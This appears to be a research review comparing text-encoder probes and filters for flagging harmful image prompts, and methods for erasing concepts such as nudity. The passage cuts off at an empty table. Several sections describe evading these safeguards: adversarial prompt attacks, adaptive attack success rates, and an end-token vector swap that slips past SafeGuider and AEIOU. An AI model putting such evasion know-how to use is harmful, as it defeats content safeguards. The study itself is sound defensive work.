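At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts, AEIOU on CLIP ViT-L caught 98.4% of harmful ones, compared with 34.9% for GuardT2I and 16.9% for Latent Guard.

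The difference in speed has little to do with depth. GuardT2I runs a language model and a sentence-similarity model with about 540 million parameters in total, while AEIOU does a few matrix operations. The developers' own timings are also much lower. Yang and colleagues report 59 milliseconds for GuardT2I on the same type of chip, and Liu and colleagues report about 1 millisecond for Latent Guard with 578 concepts. Liu and colleagues left the text encoding out of their timing and computed the concepts' vectors in advance, which may explain part of the gap.

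AEIOU also needs very little training data. With five harmless and five harmful prompts, it reached an accuracy of 95.8%, a true positive rate of 91.7% and a false positive rate of 2.8%. Accuracy rose to 97.7% with 100 prompts and 98.9% with 500, then stopped improving. So ten prompts from the right collections gave better results than Latent Guard got from tens of thousands of synthetic ones. This may be because the heads represent harm very clearly, or because the two groups of prompts differ in some simple way, such as style, that a few examples can reveal.

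### Depth or training data?

AEIOU was trained on prompts from the same collections as its test prompts. The paper's main text describes no such training for Latent Guard or GuardT2I. Wang and colleagues seem to have tested Latent Guard as released, since their AUROC of 0.758 is close to the 0.749 that its developers measured on I2P combined with COCO captions. The two test sets were similar, as Wang and colleagues also used COCO captions as harmless prompts and took about half of their harmful prompts from I2P. Retraining Latent Guard on the collections used for testing would probably have raised its score. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of reading inner heads from the effect of training on those collections.

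On I2P, AEIOU caught between 96% and 99% of the prompts, GuardT2I about 60% and Latent Guard between 24% and 36%. On a set of bluntly worded hateful prompts from the forum 4chan, Latent Guard caught 97.2% and AEIOU 98.0%. AEIOU's advantage is therefore much larger when a detector has to learn which innocent-looking prompts count as harmful than when the wording is explicit.

Familiarity can't explain everything, however. Wang and colleagues trained another version of AEIOU on harmless and openly harmful prompts, with no attacks. It still caught 98.1% of the SneakyPrompt attacks, while Latent Guard caught 24.3%. This version had also trained on COCO captions, so the harmless prompts in the test were familiar, but it had to generalise to the attacks.

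SafeGuider, which uses the encoder's final output, generalised to new attacks about as well as AEIOU. The next table compares it with the version of AEIOU that saw no attacks in training. The last two columns show GuardT2I's results in each group's tests. All figures are percentages of prompts flagged.

| Test prompts | AEIOU, no attacks in training | SafeGuider | GuardT2I in the test by Wang and colleagues | GuardT2I in the test by Qi and colleagues |
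|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 98.1 | 97.2 | 88.4 | 93.5 |
| P4D | 99.4 | 99.5 | 85.7 | 89.0 |
| Ring-A-Bell (sexual prompts only for Qi and colleagues) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.2 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 99.1 | 98.9 | 83.7 | 82.3 |
| Harmless COCO captions | 0.9 | 0.2 | 7.8 | 47.7 |

The two groups did not use identical sets of prompts, and SafeGuider had trained on other attacks, including some from MMA-Diffusion, which optimises a prompt to match the encoder's vectors for a harmful one. Differences of a point or less between AEIOU and SafeGuider therefore don't show which is better. But SafeGuider has a similar lead over GuardT2I without reading any inner layer, which makes it hard to argue that AEIOU's lead over GuardT2I and Latent Guard comes mainly from reading inner layers. The comparison with GuardT2I is uneven for both detectors, because they trained on labelled attacks and GuardT2I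 did not.

The last row also shows why numbers from different papers should be compared with caution. GuardT2I flagged 7.8% of COCO captions in one test and 47.7% in the other. Its detection rates for harmful prompts hardly changed, although a lower threshold would normally catch many more of those too, so the two groups may have run GuardT2I differently.

Liu and colleagues give a cleaner example of how much accuracy can change when the layer stays the same. They trained an ordinary safe-or-unsafe classifier on their own prompts, using the same CLIP output as Latent Guard. On I2P combined with COCO captions, the classifier's accuracy was 65.4% and Latent Guard's was 70.1%. On Unsafe Diffusion, another outside collection, the figures were 73.7% and 79.4%. The way the detector used the output changed accuracy by about five points.

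### Are inner layers harder to fool?

An attacker who knows the detector can search for prompts that keep their harmful effect but get a low harm score. Wang and colleagues expected this to be difficult with AEIOU, because the attack has to take every head into account. AEIOU raised the memory that the MMA-Diffusion attack needs from under 10 gigabytes to nearly 50. Even so, 28% of the attacks produced images that people judged harmful, compared with 75% without AEIOU. After the researchers added 25 successful attack prompts to the training set and gave them extra weight, the rate fell to 6%.

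Similar attacks on the output-based detectors did no better, succeeding at most 16% of the time against GuardT2I, or 24% with twice as many search steps, and at most 1.84% of the time against SafeGuider. The starting prompts and the tests for harmful images differed, so these rates can't be used to rank the detectors either, but they aren't evidence that inner layers are safer from attack. Yang and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both attribute their results to a conflict between evading the detector and producing a harmful image, because the more a prompt's final vectors resemble harmless ones, the less harmful content the generator gets from them.

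This conflict is weaker for SafeGuider, because it reads one vector while the generator receives all 77. When Qi and colleagues replaced the end token's vector in a harmful prompt with one from a harmless prompt, SafeGuider let it through. They argue that no actual prompt would produce such a mixture, because attention makes the vectors depend on one another. In CLIP, though, the word vectors don't depend on the end token, so the mixture is hard to produce only because the end token's vector depends on the words. AEIOU also reads only the end token, so it has the same weakness.

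### The missing experiment

To isolate the effect of depth, a researcher would train the same type of classifier on the end token's final vector and on its hidden state after each layer, using the same prompts each time, and compare the scores on the same test set. For CLIP ViT-L this means about a dozen logistic regressions, which an ordinary computer could train in minutes once it had saved the vectors.

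That comparison isn't available for any of these four detectors. The single-layer tests by Wang and colleagues come closest, because they use one scoring method and one set of prompts throughout. But they score only what the heads in each layer add, not the final vector. The final output also contains what all the earlier layers added, so a poor result for the last layer's heads doesn't imply a poor result for the final output. *DiT-Air* also compared layers, but only by the quality of the generated images.

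The experiment would need a control for averaging, because averaging many imperfect classifiers often beats using a single one, whatever layer they use. AEIOU combines 144 scores on CLIP ViT-L, so if it beat a probe on the final vector, the number of scores could be the reason. One control would be to train a classifier on each of many random projections of the final vector and average the classifiers' scores.

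The test would also need harder prompts. AEIOU and SafeGuider both detect nearly all the harmful prompts in the usual collections, which leaves little room for one layer to outperform another. The matched pairs that Liu and colleagues generated would be harder to classify, because the harmful and harmless versions share their subject and style. The researcher should also keep whole collections of both harmful and harmless prompts out of training, and repeat the test with several random splits. If the best inner layer still detected more harmful prompts than the final output at a false positive rate of 1%, that would be good evidence that reading from an inner layer itself improves detection.

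## Do the probes detect harm, or the wording of the test prompts?

A probe learns whatever separates its two groups of training prompts, and harm may not be the only difference between them. Wang and colleagues took all of AEIOU's harmless prompts from the COCO photo captions and discarded every caption that contained a sensitive word, which left 25,008. Their largest collection of harmful prompts, I2P, came from people using Stable Diffusion. A caption might read "a man riding a horse on a beach", while a user might type "portrait of a fallen knight, oil painting, dramatic lighting, highly detailed". A probe could score well by distinguishing captions from user prompts, without detecting harm.

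If the probes respond to style, that would affect the comparison of layers as well as the overall scores. The peak in CLIP's middle layers would show where style is easiest to read, and harm might be easiest to read in other layers.

### How the harmless and harmful prompts differ

Length alone partly reveals whether a prompt comes from I2P or COCO. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022), which introduced I2P, reports that its prompts average 20 tokens. COCO captions usually have ten or eleven words. CLIP's end token reflects this difference even before the first layer.

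Schramowski and colleagues built I2P from 26 keywords for unwanted content. They searched for each keyword on Lexica, an archive of Stable Diffusion pictures, and collected the prompts for up to 250 images. Lexica matches keywords to images, so the wording of the prompts played no direct part in the selection. AEIOU flagged nearly all of the prompts, but Perspective, a tool that rates abusive language, rated only 1.5% of them as toxic, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 turned them into inappropriate images about 39% of the time. Two automatic classifiers judged the images, and one of them tends to flag unobjectionable pictures.

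Those numbers are consistent with a detector that recognises a prompt's source, but they don't prove that it does. A company might well want to block a prompt that produces an inappropriate image four times in ten. Many I2P prompts are also more explicit than you would expect from the toxicity figure. *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks* (2023) found that the prompt filter of Midjourney, a commercial image generator, would have blocked 34% of them.

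Two of the smaller harmful collections look more like captions. According to *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), researchers selected the 4chan prompts by keeping toxic posts whose sentence structure matched COCO captions, then choosing the 500 most descriptive. Wang and colleagues also sampled 1,143 mainly sexual prompts from LAION-COCO, a collection of machine-written image captions.

| Prompts | Written as | Risky words | Flagged by AEIOU on CLIP ViT-L |
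|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, harmless | captions | filtered out | 0.85% |
| LAION-COCO, harmful | captions | not measured | 99.8% |
| 4chan, harmful | sentences built like captions | yes | 98.0% |
| I2P, harmful | user prompts | in about a third | 96.5% to 98.6% |
| Harmless user prompts | user prompts | some | not tested |
| Harmless captions with risky words | captions | yes | not tested |

The results for 4chan and LAION-COCO make it unlikely that AEIOU only recognises the style of user prompts. It could still combine two shortcuts, flagging any caption that contains risky words and any text that doesn't look like a caption. Testing the two untested groups would show whether it does. So far, the false positive rate of 0.85% applies only to harmless captions from which Wang and colleagues had already filtered sensitive words.

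### Probes on language models fail on new collections

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), a different group from AEIOU's developers, studied the same problem in language models in *False Sense of Security*. In seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, they trained a classifier on the last token's final hidden state. The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones came from one of two collections of dangerous requests.

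The classifiers were at least 98.8% accurate on new prompts from the same collections, but they caught only 0% to 43% of the harmful prompts from two other collections. They still recognised 79% to 95% of the harmless prompts from another new collection, so they failed mainly by missing harmful prompts.

Further experiments looked at what the classifiers had learned:

- A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short sequences of words, scored between 84% and 100% on familiar collections, and mostly above 95%. It used no hidden states at all.
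- GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, replaced the harmful content with something innocent but kept the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers recognised only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased the innocent versions, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.
- On harmless questions with risky words, such as "How to kill a Python process", the classifiers raised false alarms 40% to 80% of the time.

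Wang, Wei and colleagues conclude that the probes learned phrasing and trigger words rather than harm, and that this weakness is inherent to probing. The first conclusion is well supported for these training sets, but the second is overstated. The training data contained few if any harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones, so probes could do well in training by relying on wording. When asked directly whether prompts were safe, the three models tested this way were correct at least 96.5% of the time. The models can evidently distinguish harmful prompts from safe ones, even though these probes did not detect the difference.

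They also compared the first, middle and last layers of three models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the middle and last layers scored almost the same on familiar collections, at 99.6% and 99.5%. On an unfamiliar harmful collection, the last layer caught 41.7% and the middle layer 31.7%. In the other two models, the middle layer scored slightly higher on both familiar and unfamiliar collections. Similar scores on familiar prompts can hide a large difference on new ones. These percentages don't apply to CLIP or T5, but the single-layer tests of AEIOU have the same weakness, because its training and test prompts came from one pool.

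### Matched pairs

One remedy is to compare prompts that differ only in the harmful element, like the matched pairs in CoPro, the dataset Liu and colleagues built for Latent Guard. A language model wrote both versions, so a probe can't separate them by whether they came from a caption or a user.

CoPro contains 226,104 prompts on 723 harmful concepts. Liu and colleagues kept 145 of those concepts out of training. Latent Guard reached an AUROC of 0.944 on these new concepts, and 0.913 when synonyms replaced the concept's name. It scored lower on collections that other researchers had assembled, with 0.873 on Unsafe Diffusion and even less on I2P combined with COCO captions. Testing on new concepts therefore can't replace testing on whole collections that played no part in training.

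Even with matched pairs, a detector may also just be spotting words. On prompts about new concepts, a list of banned words was 89.5% accurate when the harmful versions contained those words, slightly better than Latent Guard's 86.7%. When synonyms replaced the listed words, the list's accuracy fell to 48.2%, while Latent Guard's was 82.4%. A comparison of layers would need the synonym version, plus harmless prompts with risky words, such as "a girl shooting a basketball" or "a naked flame". A probe should do badly on these prompts at an early layer that mostly represents single words, but not at a layer that has combined the words.

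The harmless half of the data matters in training too. When Liu and colleagues trained without the harmless prompts, the AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.922 on prompts that named the concept and from 0.914 to 0.607 on synonyms. A detector can therefore score well on explicit wording and do little better than chance on a paraphrase. The experiment removed all the harmless prompts at once, so it doesn't show how much the pairing itself contributes.

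### Random labels as a control

A probe can also score well by memorising. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label. "Dog" might always get label 17, whatever the sentence. Such labels carry no meaning, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and remembering its label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

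$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the random labels}$$

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" reports results for probes that predicted parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on random labels, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The network's high score on the real task is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, because the network could learn almost any labelling of words.

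Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's first two layers differently. The first layer had higher accuracy (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify words more easily from the first layer. Similarly, a probe on an early layer of a text encoder might do well on harmful prompts simply because explicit words are easy to identify there.

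*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, still presents control tasks as a baseline for judging probes. But *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that giving each word a fixed label removes the ambiguity of real language and can make the control task trivial. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one, so selectivity depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise.

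Random labels would not reveal the problem with AEIOU's data, because a probe that detects only style would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, giving it high selectivity. A better control would be to train probes at every layer to tell harmless user prompts from harmless captions. If these probes did best in the same layers as the harm probes, that peak would be poor evidence of where the encoder represents harm.

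Researchers can also run the same probe on an untrained encoder. Maruyama and Pace describe a similar test on a language model in an informal forum post. Near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing, a simple harmfulness direction reached an AUROC of about 0.9. The AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 when another model reworded the test prompts. The forum's automated screening rejected the post, so it is only an illustration of the method.

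### What prompt filters miss

Even a detector that responds to harm may respond only to some kinds of it. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,432 prompts in 14 categories, which include logos, cartoon characters and political figures as well as sex and violence. GPT-4o rewrote the prompts to make their style more consistent, and people checked that the resulting images showed the intended content. The prompts' average perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is to a language model, was 86, compared with 2,587 for I2P.

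Zhang and colleagues then put safety filters in front of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured the share of prompts that still led to a risky image. An open text classifier cut that share from 97.6% to 1.3% for explicit pornography, but only from 73.7% to 62.7% for logos and from 82.6% to 58.8% for cartoon characters. Its developers had not designed it to detect copyright problems. A probe has the same limitation, because what it classifies as harmful depends on its training examples.

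The result for pornography also looks better than it is, because the filter test contained no harmless prompts. When Wang and colleagues ran the same classifier as a baseline for AEIOU, it flagged 35% of the harmless COCO captions. A keyword list did better than the classifier in most of the 14 categories, but Zhang and colleagues had written it for this dataset. Its success suggests that most of the prompts name their risky content fairly openly. The dataset would be a good source of harmful prompts in a uniform style for a study of layers, if someone wrote matching harmless prompts.

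### Evidence that AEIOU does detect harm

The best argument for AEIOU is that the version trained without attacks still flagged at least 98% of the prompts from each of five attack methods. The classifiers in *False Sense of Security* failed at a similar task, which strengthens the argument. Wang and colleagues attribute AEIOU's result to the meaning that adversarial prompts share with ordinary harmful ones.

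However, the probes may be flagging adversarial prompts simply because they don't resemble captions. All the harmless prompts in training were captions, and many adversarial prompts contain word fragments or strange substitutions that no caption would. Testing the probes on harmless prompts with typing errors, invented names or random symbols would help show whether they detect harm or unusual wording.

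Another experiment is harder to explain by style. Wang and colleagues traced AEIOU's scores back to individual words in 100 explicit prompts and deleted the words identified as harmful. The number of prompts that produced harmful images fell from 87 to 5. If the scores had depended only on style, deleting those words should have left most of the images harmful, so AEIOU probably responds to explicit harmful content. The experiment is much weaker evidence about innocently worded I2P prompts, where style could matter more.

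None of this makes the detector secure, and an attacker who knows how it works still succeeds in some cases.

### What a low false positive rate means in practice

When harmful prompts are rare, even AEIOU's low false positive rate produces many wrong flags. If a share $p$ of all prompts is harmful, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

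where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Suppose that a service receives a million prompts, of which 1% are harmful, and uses a detector with AEIOU's rates of 98.3% and 0.85%. It catches about 9,830 of the 10,000 harmful prompts and wrongly flags about 8,415 of the 990,000 harmless ones. Nearly half of all flags are wrong.

Catching every harmful prompt would add 170 correct flags, while halving the false positive rate would remove more than 4,000 wrong ones. If only 1 in 1,000 prompts were harmful, about nine in ten flags would be wrong.

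These figures assume that the detector flags harmless user prompts at the same rate as filtered COCO captions, which AEIOU's published tests don't establish. If it flagged 5% of harmless user prompts instead, it would raise 49,500 false alarms, about five for every harmful prompt caught.

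## Is the layer that shows harm best also the layer where it can be removed?

A probe can find harmful meaning at a layer even if the generator never uses it. To test whether the generator uses it, researchers run the same prompt twice from the same starting noise, once normally and once after subtracting a concept's direction, such as the one for nudity, from the hidden states at one layer. If the nudity disappears and the rest of the picture stays the same, the generator depended on what they subtracted.

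The rest of the image matters because an edit that wrecks the hidden states also removes nudity. A test that only looks for naked bodies would count an image of an empty room as a success.

The depth of an edit affects its consequences too. Each layer adds its output to a running sum, so subtracting a vector $v$ after layer $l$ changes the last hidden states by

$$\Delta Z^L = -v + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} \Delta_k$$

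where $\Delta_k$ is the resulting change in what layer $k$ adds. After the last layer the sum is empty, and only the final normalisation stands between the edit and the generator. An edit after layer 2 changes the input of every later layer. Those layers may restore the concept from whatever the edit missed, or spread the damage to the rest of the prompt. The best layer for removing a concept can therefore differ from the best layer for detecting it.

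### Splitting hidden states into features

Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026) test the effect of layer depth most directly in *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*. Their method, CLEAR, automatically chooses a single layer of the text encoder to edit. They tested it mainly on two video models, Wan2.2-5B and CogVideoX-2B, which use T5-based text encoders much as image models do.

CLEAR relies on a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of many features, of which only a few are active at a time. Its first half computes the features,

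$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}h + b_{enc})$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Its second half multiplies $f$ by another matrix, $W_{dec}$, to get $\hat{h}$, an approximation of the original hidden state. Training minimises

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most features towards zero. CLEAR's autoencoder has 131,072 features, while a hidden state in T5-XXL has 4,096 numbers. With that many features, each can ideally represent a single thing, such as a parachute, so a researcher can remove that feature without changing the others.

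To find the features that belong to a concept, Xie and colleagues had a language model write prompts in pairs, such as "a stunt performer with a parachute over a desert landscape" and the same text without the parachute. Each feature gets a weight based on its activation $f_i^{neg}$ on the prompts without the concept:

$$m_i = 1 - \frac{f_i^{neg}}{\max_k f_k^{neg}}$$

CLEAR then subtracts the weighted features from the hidden states, with a strength $\gamma$ that is 10 in the main tests:

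$$h' = h - \gamma\, W_{dec}(f \odot m)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists number by number.

These weights depend only on the prompts without the concept, so any feature those prompts rarely activate gets a weight near 1, even if it has nothing to do with parachutes. If none of those prompts mentioned a church, CLEAR would also subtract most of the church from a prompt about a parachute landing beside one.

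### How CLEAR chooses a layer

Testing each of the encoder's 24 layers separately would take 24 training runs. CLEAR needs only one, because it learns a preference $\alpha_l$ for each layer during training. The layers' shares are

$$p_l = \frac{\exp\big((\log \alpha_l + g_l)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j} \exp\big((\log \alpha_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

where the $g_l$ are random numbers that make the search try different layers. The temperature $\tau$ falls from 1 to 0.1 during training, so the shares start out spread over many layers and end up almost entirely on one. All layers share one autoencoder, which works because hidden states have the same width throughout the encoder.

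Training alternates between two steps. One improves the autoencoder on the layers that currently have the largest shares. The other keeps the autoencoder fixed and adjusts the preferences to minimise its reconstruction loss plus

$$\log\left(1 + \frac{S_{shared}}{S_{specific}}\right)$$

$S_{specific}$ is the total feature activation weighted by $m$, and $S_{shared}$ is the same total weighted by $1 - m$. This term is small at layers where the concept's own features dominate. The process takes about two hours per concept on an Nvidia H100.

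In Wan2.2-5B, the search selected layer 2 for springer dogs, layer 6 for parachutes, and layer 18 for nudity, cassette players and chainsaws (layers are numbered 0 to 23). Xie and colleagues conclude that ordinary objects sit in shallower layers and complex, sensitive concepts in deeper ones, but cassette players and chainsaws are ordinary objects with the same selected layer as nudity.

For three concepts, they also tried a handful of layers by hand, and each time one of these removed more of the concept than the layer the search had chosen. The percentages are shares of video frames that show the concept.

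| Concept | No edit | Layer chosen by the search | Best layer found by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springer dog | 23.6% | 4.8% (layer 2) | 0.0% (layer 12) |
| Parachute | 89.6% | 18.4% (layer 6) | 15.8% (layer 8) |
| Nudity | 67.3% | 10.9% (layer 18) | 4.2% (layer 16) |

For parachutes, the layer that shows the concept best is close to the layer where removal works best. For springer dogs, the two are ten layers apart and both work fairly well, so there may be no single right depth. For nudity, removal at layer 16 damaged the picture more than removal at layer 18. An automatic score for image quality fell from 0.69 to 0.56 at layer 16, but only to 0.68 at layer 18.

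### What happens at other layers

In the main test on Wan2.2-5B, CLEAR reduced the share of frames with nudity from 67.3% to 11.1%, as measured by NudeNet, an open nudity detector. The best earlier method, T2VUnlearning, which retrains the video model, reached 18.6%. On CogVideoX-2B, CLEAR reduced the share from 56.1% to 14.6%. Results for objects were similar. The share of frames with French horns fell from 70.4% to 7.8%, compared with 26.8% for the best earlier method (26.4% in the paper's full table).

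CLEAR also removed more of the rest of the prompt than T2VUnlearning did. In the nudity test on Wan2.2-5B, a score for how well the video matches the prompt fell from 0.231 to 0.175 with CLEAR, while with T2VUnlearning it was 0.217. You would expect this if the weights also pick up unrelated features.

Xie and colleagues describe V-shaped curves, in which erasure works best at one depth and weakens on either side. Their layer-by-layer results for nudity don't have that shape:

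| Edited layer | Frames with nudity | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 0.231 |
| 2 | 6.2% | 0.081 |
| 6 | 1.9% | 0.102 |
| 10 | 2.6% | 0.050 |
| 14 | 1.5% | 0.074 |
| 16 | 4.2% | 0.100 |
| 18 | 32.9% | 0.193 |
| 20 | 13.4% | 0.165 |
| 22 | 28.0% | 0.185 |

Erasing at each tested layer from 2 to 16 removed more nudity than erasing at layer 18, but the resulting videos barely matched the prompt. Erasing at the late layers removed less nudity but kept the videos closer to the prompt, so layer 18 is at best a good compromise between removing nudity and following the prompt.

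Even that is uncertain, because the strength of the edit matters as much as its depth. At the layer chosen by the search, a strength of 8 left nudity in 28.4% of frames, with a match of 0.194. A strength of 12 left only 3.2%, but the match fell to 0.093, about the same as at layers 6 and 16. The earlier layers may therefore differ from layer 18 mainly in how strongly the same setting affects them. A weaker setting might also explain why layer 18 scores 32.9% in this table and about 11% elsewhere in the paper, since its figures here are close to those for a strength of 8. A fair comparison would adjust the strength at each layer until all the videos matched their prompts equally well, then count the frames with nudity.

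It is also unclear how much the autoencoder helps. As a simpler alternative, Xie and colleagues subtracted the average difference between the hidden states of prompts with and without nudity. This left nudity in 24.5% of frames and gave a match of 0.199. CLEAR did better at strength 10 but slightly worse on both measures at strength 8.

A late layer can also work in CLIP. Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 10 of the 12 layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder, keeping only the 32 most active of 3,072 features for each token. They ran a list of words such as "naked" and "nude" through the autoencoder and used its output to steer prompts away from nudity. Across four collections of adversarial prompts, the share of prompts that still produced the unwanted content fell from an average of 87% to 4.3%, and pictures for ordinary captions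 matched their text almost as well as before. But they fixed the layer at 10, so we can't tell whether a middle layer would have done better.

### Removing the harmful direction from every head

Wang and colleagues ran a removal experiment with the directions that AEIOU uses for detection. For each attention head, they took the part of the head's contribution $c$ that lies along its harmful direction $u$, and subtracted a fraction $\beta$ of it:

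$$\hat{c} = c - \beta\, \frac{c \cdot u}{\|u\|^2}\, u$$

At $\beta = 1$, nothing is left along that direction. They did this at every token, assuming that directions learned at the end token also apply to the other tokens.

As $\beta$ increased, harmful content gradually disappeared. With "a beautiful naked woman", the image kept its structure up to about $\beta = 0.68$ and then changed abruptly. The woman turned away and covered herself, and in the end only her head and shoulders were visible. With "a man with blood all over his face", the blood began to look like oil stains, and some dirty marks remained even at $\beta = 1$. On 100 explicit prompts, the number of harmful images fell steadily, while the images matched their prompts only slightly less well.

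This is good evidence that the generator depends on something these directions capture. But the edit changes all heads in all layers at once, so the result doesn't show which heads or layers matter. Wang and colleagues also found that image quality often dropped, because the edited vectors no longer resembled those the generator normally receives. They therefore recommend the method for understanding the encoder, not for erasing concepts.

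The remaining marks on the man's face may have a simple cause. The edit changes only what the heads add, so the starting vector of "blood" stays in the running sum. There is also a mathematical reason why a good direction for detection can be a poor one for removal. AEIOU's direction is $u = S^{-1}\delta$, where $\delta$ is the difference between the two groups' averages and $S$ describes the spread within them. Removing everything along $u$ leaves a difference of

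$$\delta - \frac{u \cdot \delta}{u \cdot u}\, u$$

which is zero only if $u$ and $\delta$ point the same way. Suppose that the groups differ by 1 in each of two dimensions, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The best linear probe separates them by 1.12 standard deviations before the edit and still by 0.37 afterwards. A different probe, or the generator, could pick up what remains.

### Retraining the encoder

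Another way to remove a concept is to retrain the text encoder and leave the generator unchanged. *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* (Ahn and Jung) does this with a method called DES, which moves the encoder's output for sexual prompts towards its output for very different, harmless prompts, while keeping the output for harmless prompts close to the original. After 90 seconds of training, the average success rate of four kinds of adversarial prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 78% to 0.5%. AdvUnlearn, an earlier method that retrains the encoder against optimised attacks, reduced it to 1.4%.

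*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains the text encoder against a classifier trained to distinguish prompts with nudity from matched prompts without it. The encoder learns to make its outputs for the two kinds of prompt indistinguishable. Five seconds of training on 250 pairs of prompts reduced the average success rate of three attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 92.6% to 1.1%.

Both methods show that changing the text encoder alone can suppress a concept. Farashah and colleagues also prove a bound that connects separability to the picture. If $R_c$ and $R_s$ are the shares of nude and safe prompts that produce nudity, then

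$$R_c \le R_s + \max\,|\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}|$$

The maximum is taken over a family of classifiers on the encoder's final output, which must include ones that predict how likely the generator is to draw nudity. If the best classifier flagged 60% of nude prompts and 50% of safe ones, nude prompts could produce nudity at most 10 percentage points more often than safe ones. The bound holds because the generator can't respond to a difference that isn't in its input. The reverse does not hold, because a classifier may detect a difference that doesn't affect how often the generator draws nudity.

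Farashah and colleagues measured separability at each layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4's encoder. They averaged the hidden states over the words in a prompt, trained a linear classifier on these averages and computed $2(1 - 2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the classifier's error rate on new prompts. This score is 2 for perfect separation and 0 for guessing. In the original encoder, nude prompts and their matched safe versions were separable at every layer. TEA reduced separability at every layer, most strongly in the final ones. DES reduced it less but blocked the same three attacks almost as well, and the attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time on average. The drop in separability is therefore a poor guide to how much nudity the generator will still produce.

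In a control test that compared nude prompts with unrelated COCO captions instead of matched prompts, the score stayed close to 2 in the original encoder and in both retrained ones. A probe trained to tell nude prompts from COCO captions could therefore remain almost perfect on an encoder that hardly ever leads to nude images any more. AEIOU also used COCO captions as its harmless prompts, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about what the generator uses.

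Retraining doesn't show which layer is best for removing harm either. TEA's effect may be largest in the final layers simply because its training objective applies to the encoder's output. The choice of token positions does matter, because attention spreads the harmful meaning beyond the words that carry the concept. When Farashah and colleagues aligned only those words, 28.3% of the prompts from the MMA-Diffusion attack still worked, compared with 1.2% when they aligned every word.

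### How far the best layers agree

Nudity in Wan2.2-5B is the only case where one study provides both probe scores and removal results for many layers. The probes that Xie and colleagues trained on its text encoder did best at layers 20 and 21 and almost as well at layer 18, the layer CLEAR chose. Some agreement is expected, because CLEAR's search rewards separation and so would tend to choose a layer where probes do well. The layer-by-layer edits are more independent of the probe scores, and they suppressed nudity most at layers 6 and 14, though they also did a lot of damage to the rest of the prompt.

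The evidence for CLIP comes from separate studies of different concepts. Wang and colleagues detected harmful prompts best in the middle layers, Kim and Ghadiyaram removed nudity at layer 10, and Basu and colleagues found that edits to objects and styles worked only in the first layer. These results suggest that a concept can be removed at a layer far from those where probes detect it best.

Developers can therefore choose a layer for a filter by probe accuracy alone, but to erase a concept they have to generate images with edits at several layers and check what else each edit removes.

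## Where is harmful meaning readable in newer image models?

Almost all layer-by-layer measurements of harmful prompts come from CLIP and T5, but many recent image models use a large language model as their text encoder. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an Alibaba paper, lists the encoders of five such models. Z-Image-Turbo uses Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters, and Qwen-Image uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which can read pictures as well as text. HunyuanImage 2.1 combines Qwen2.5-VL-7B with ByT5, a relative of T5. FLUX.2 klein uses Qwen3-8B, and InternVL-U uses InternVL3.5.

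Nobody appears to have published probe scores for harmful prompts at every layer of any of these encoders. The available evidence covers the encoders' final output, the generator's layers, and language models unrelated to images.

### A classifier on the encoder's output

InGuard's developers trained a small classifier for each of the five image models. It first averages the encoder's output vectors $e_i$ over the prompt,

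$$\bar{e} = \frac{\sum_i m_i e_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for a real token and 0 for padding. A small neural network, nonlinear like SafeGuider's, then grades the result from 0 to 5 for pornography and from 0 to 5 for gore, and checks whether the prompt asks for one of five protected characters, such as Elsa or SpongeBob.

They tested the classifiers on their own benchmark, RevGen, which contains 10,000 prompts in English and Chinese. A model that can describe pictures wrote prompts from real images, and a language model rewrote some of them to include cartoon characters. Of these prompts, 2,400 are pornographic, 2,104 are gory and about 2,500 ask for a protected character. The harmless prompts include borderline cases, such as "a round blue robot animal without ears", which resembles the character Doraemon but isn't him. Because the same process produced both harmful and harmless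 prompts, a classifier can't separate them by source as easily as it can separate I2P from COCO captions.

The next table compares these classifiers with two that use separate multilingual text models, mBERT and mE5. The middle three columns give the share of prompts each classifier graded correctly, and the last column gives the share of harmless prompts it flagged.

| What the classifier reads | Added parameters | Pornography | Gore | Characters | False alarms |
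|---|---|---|---|---|---|
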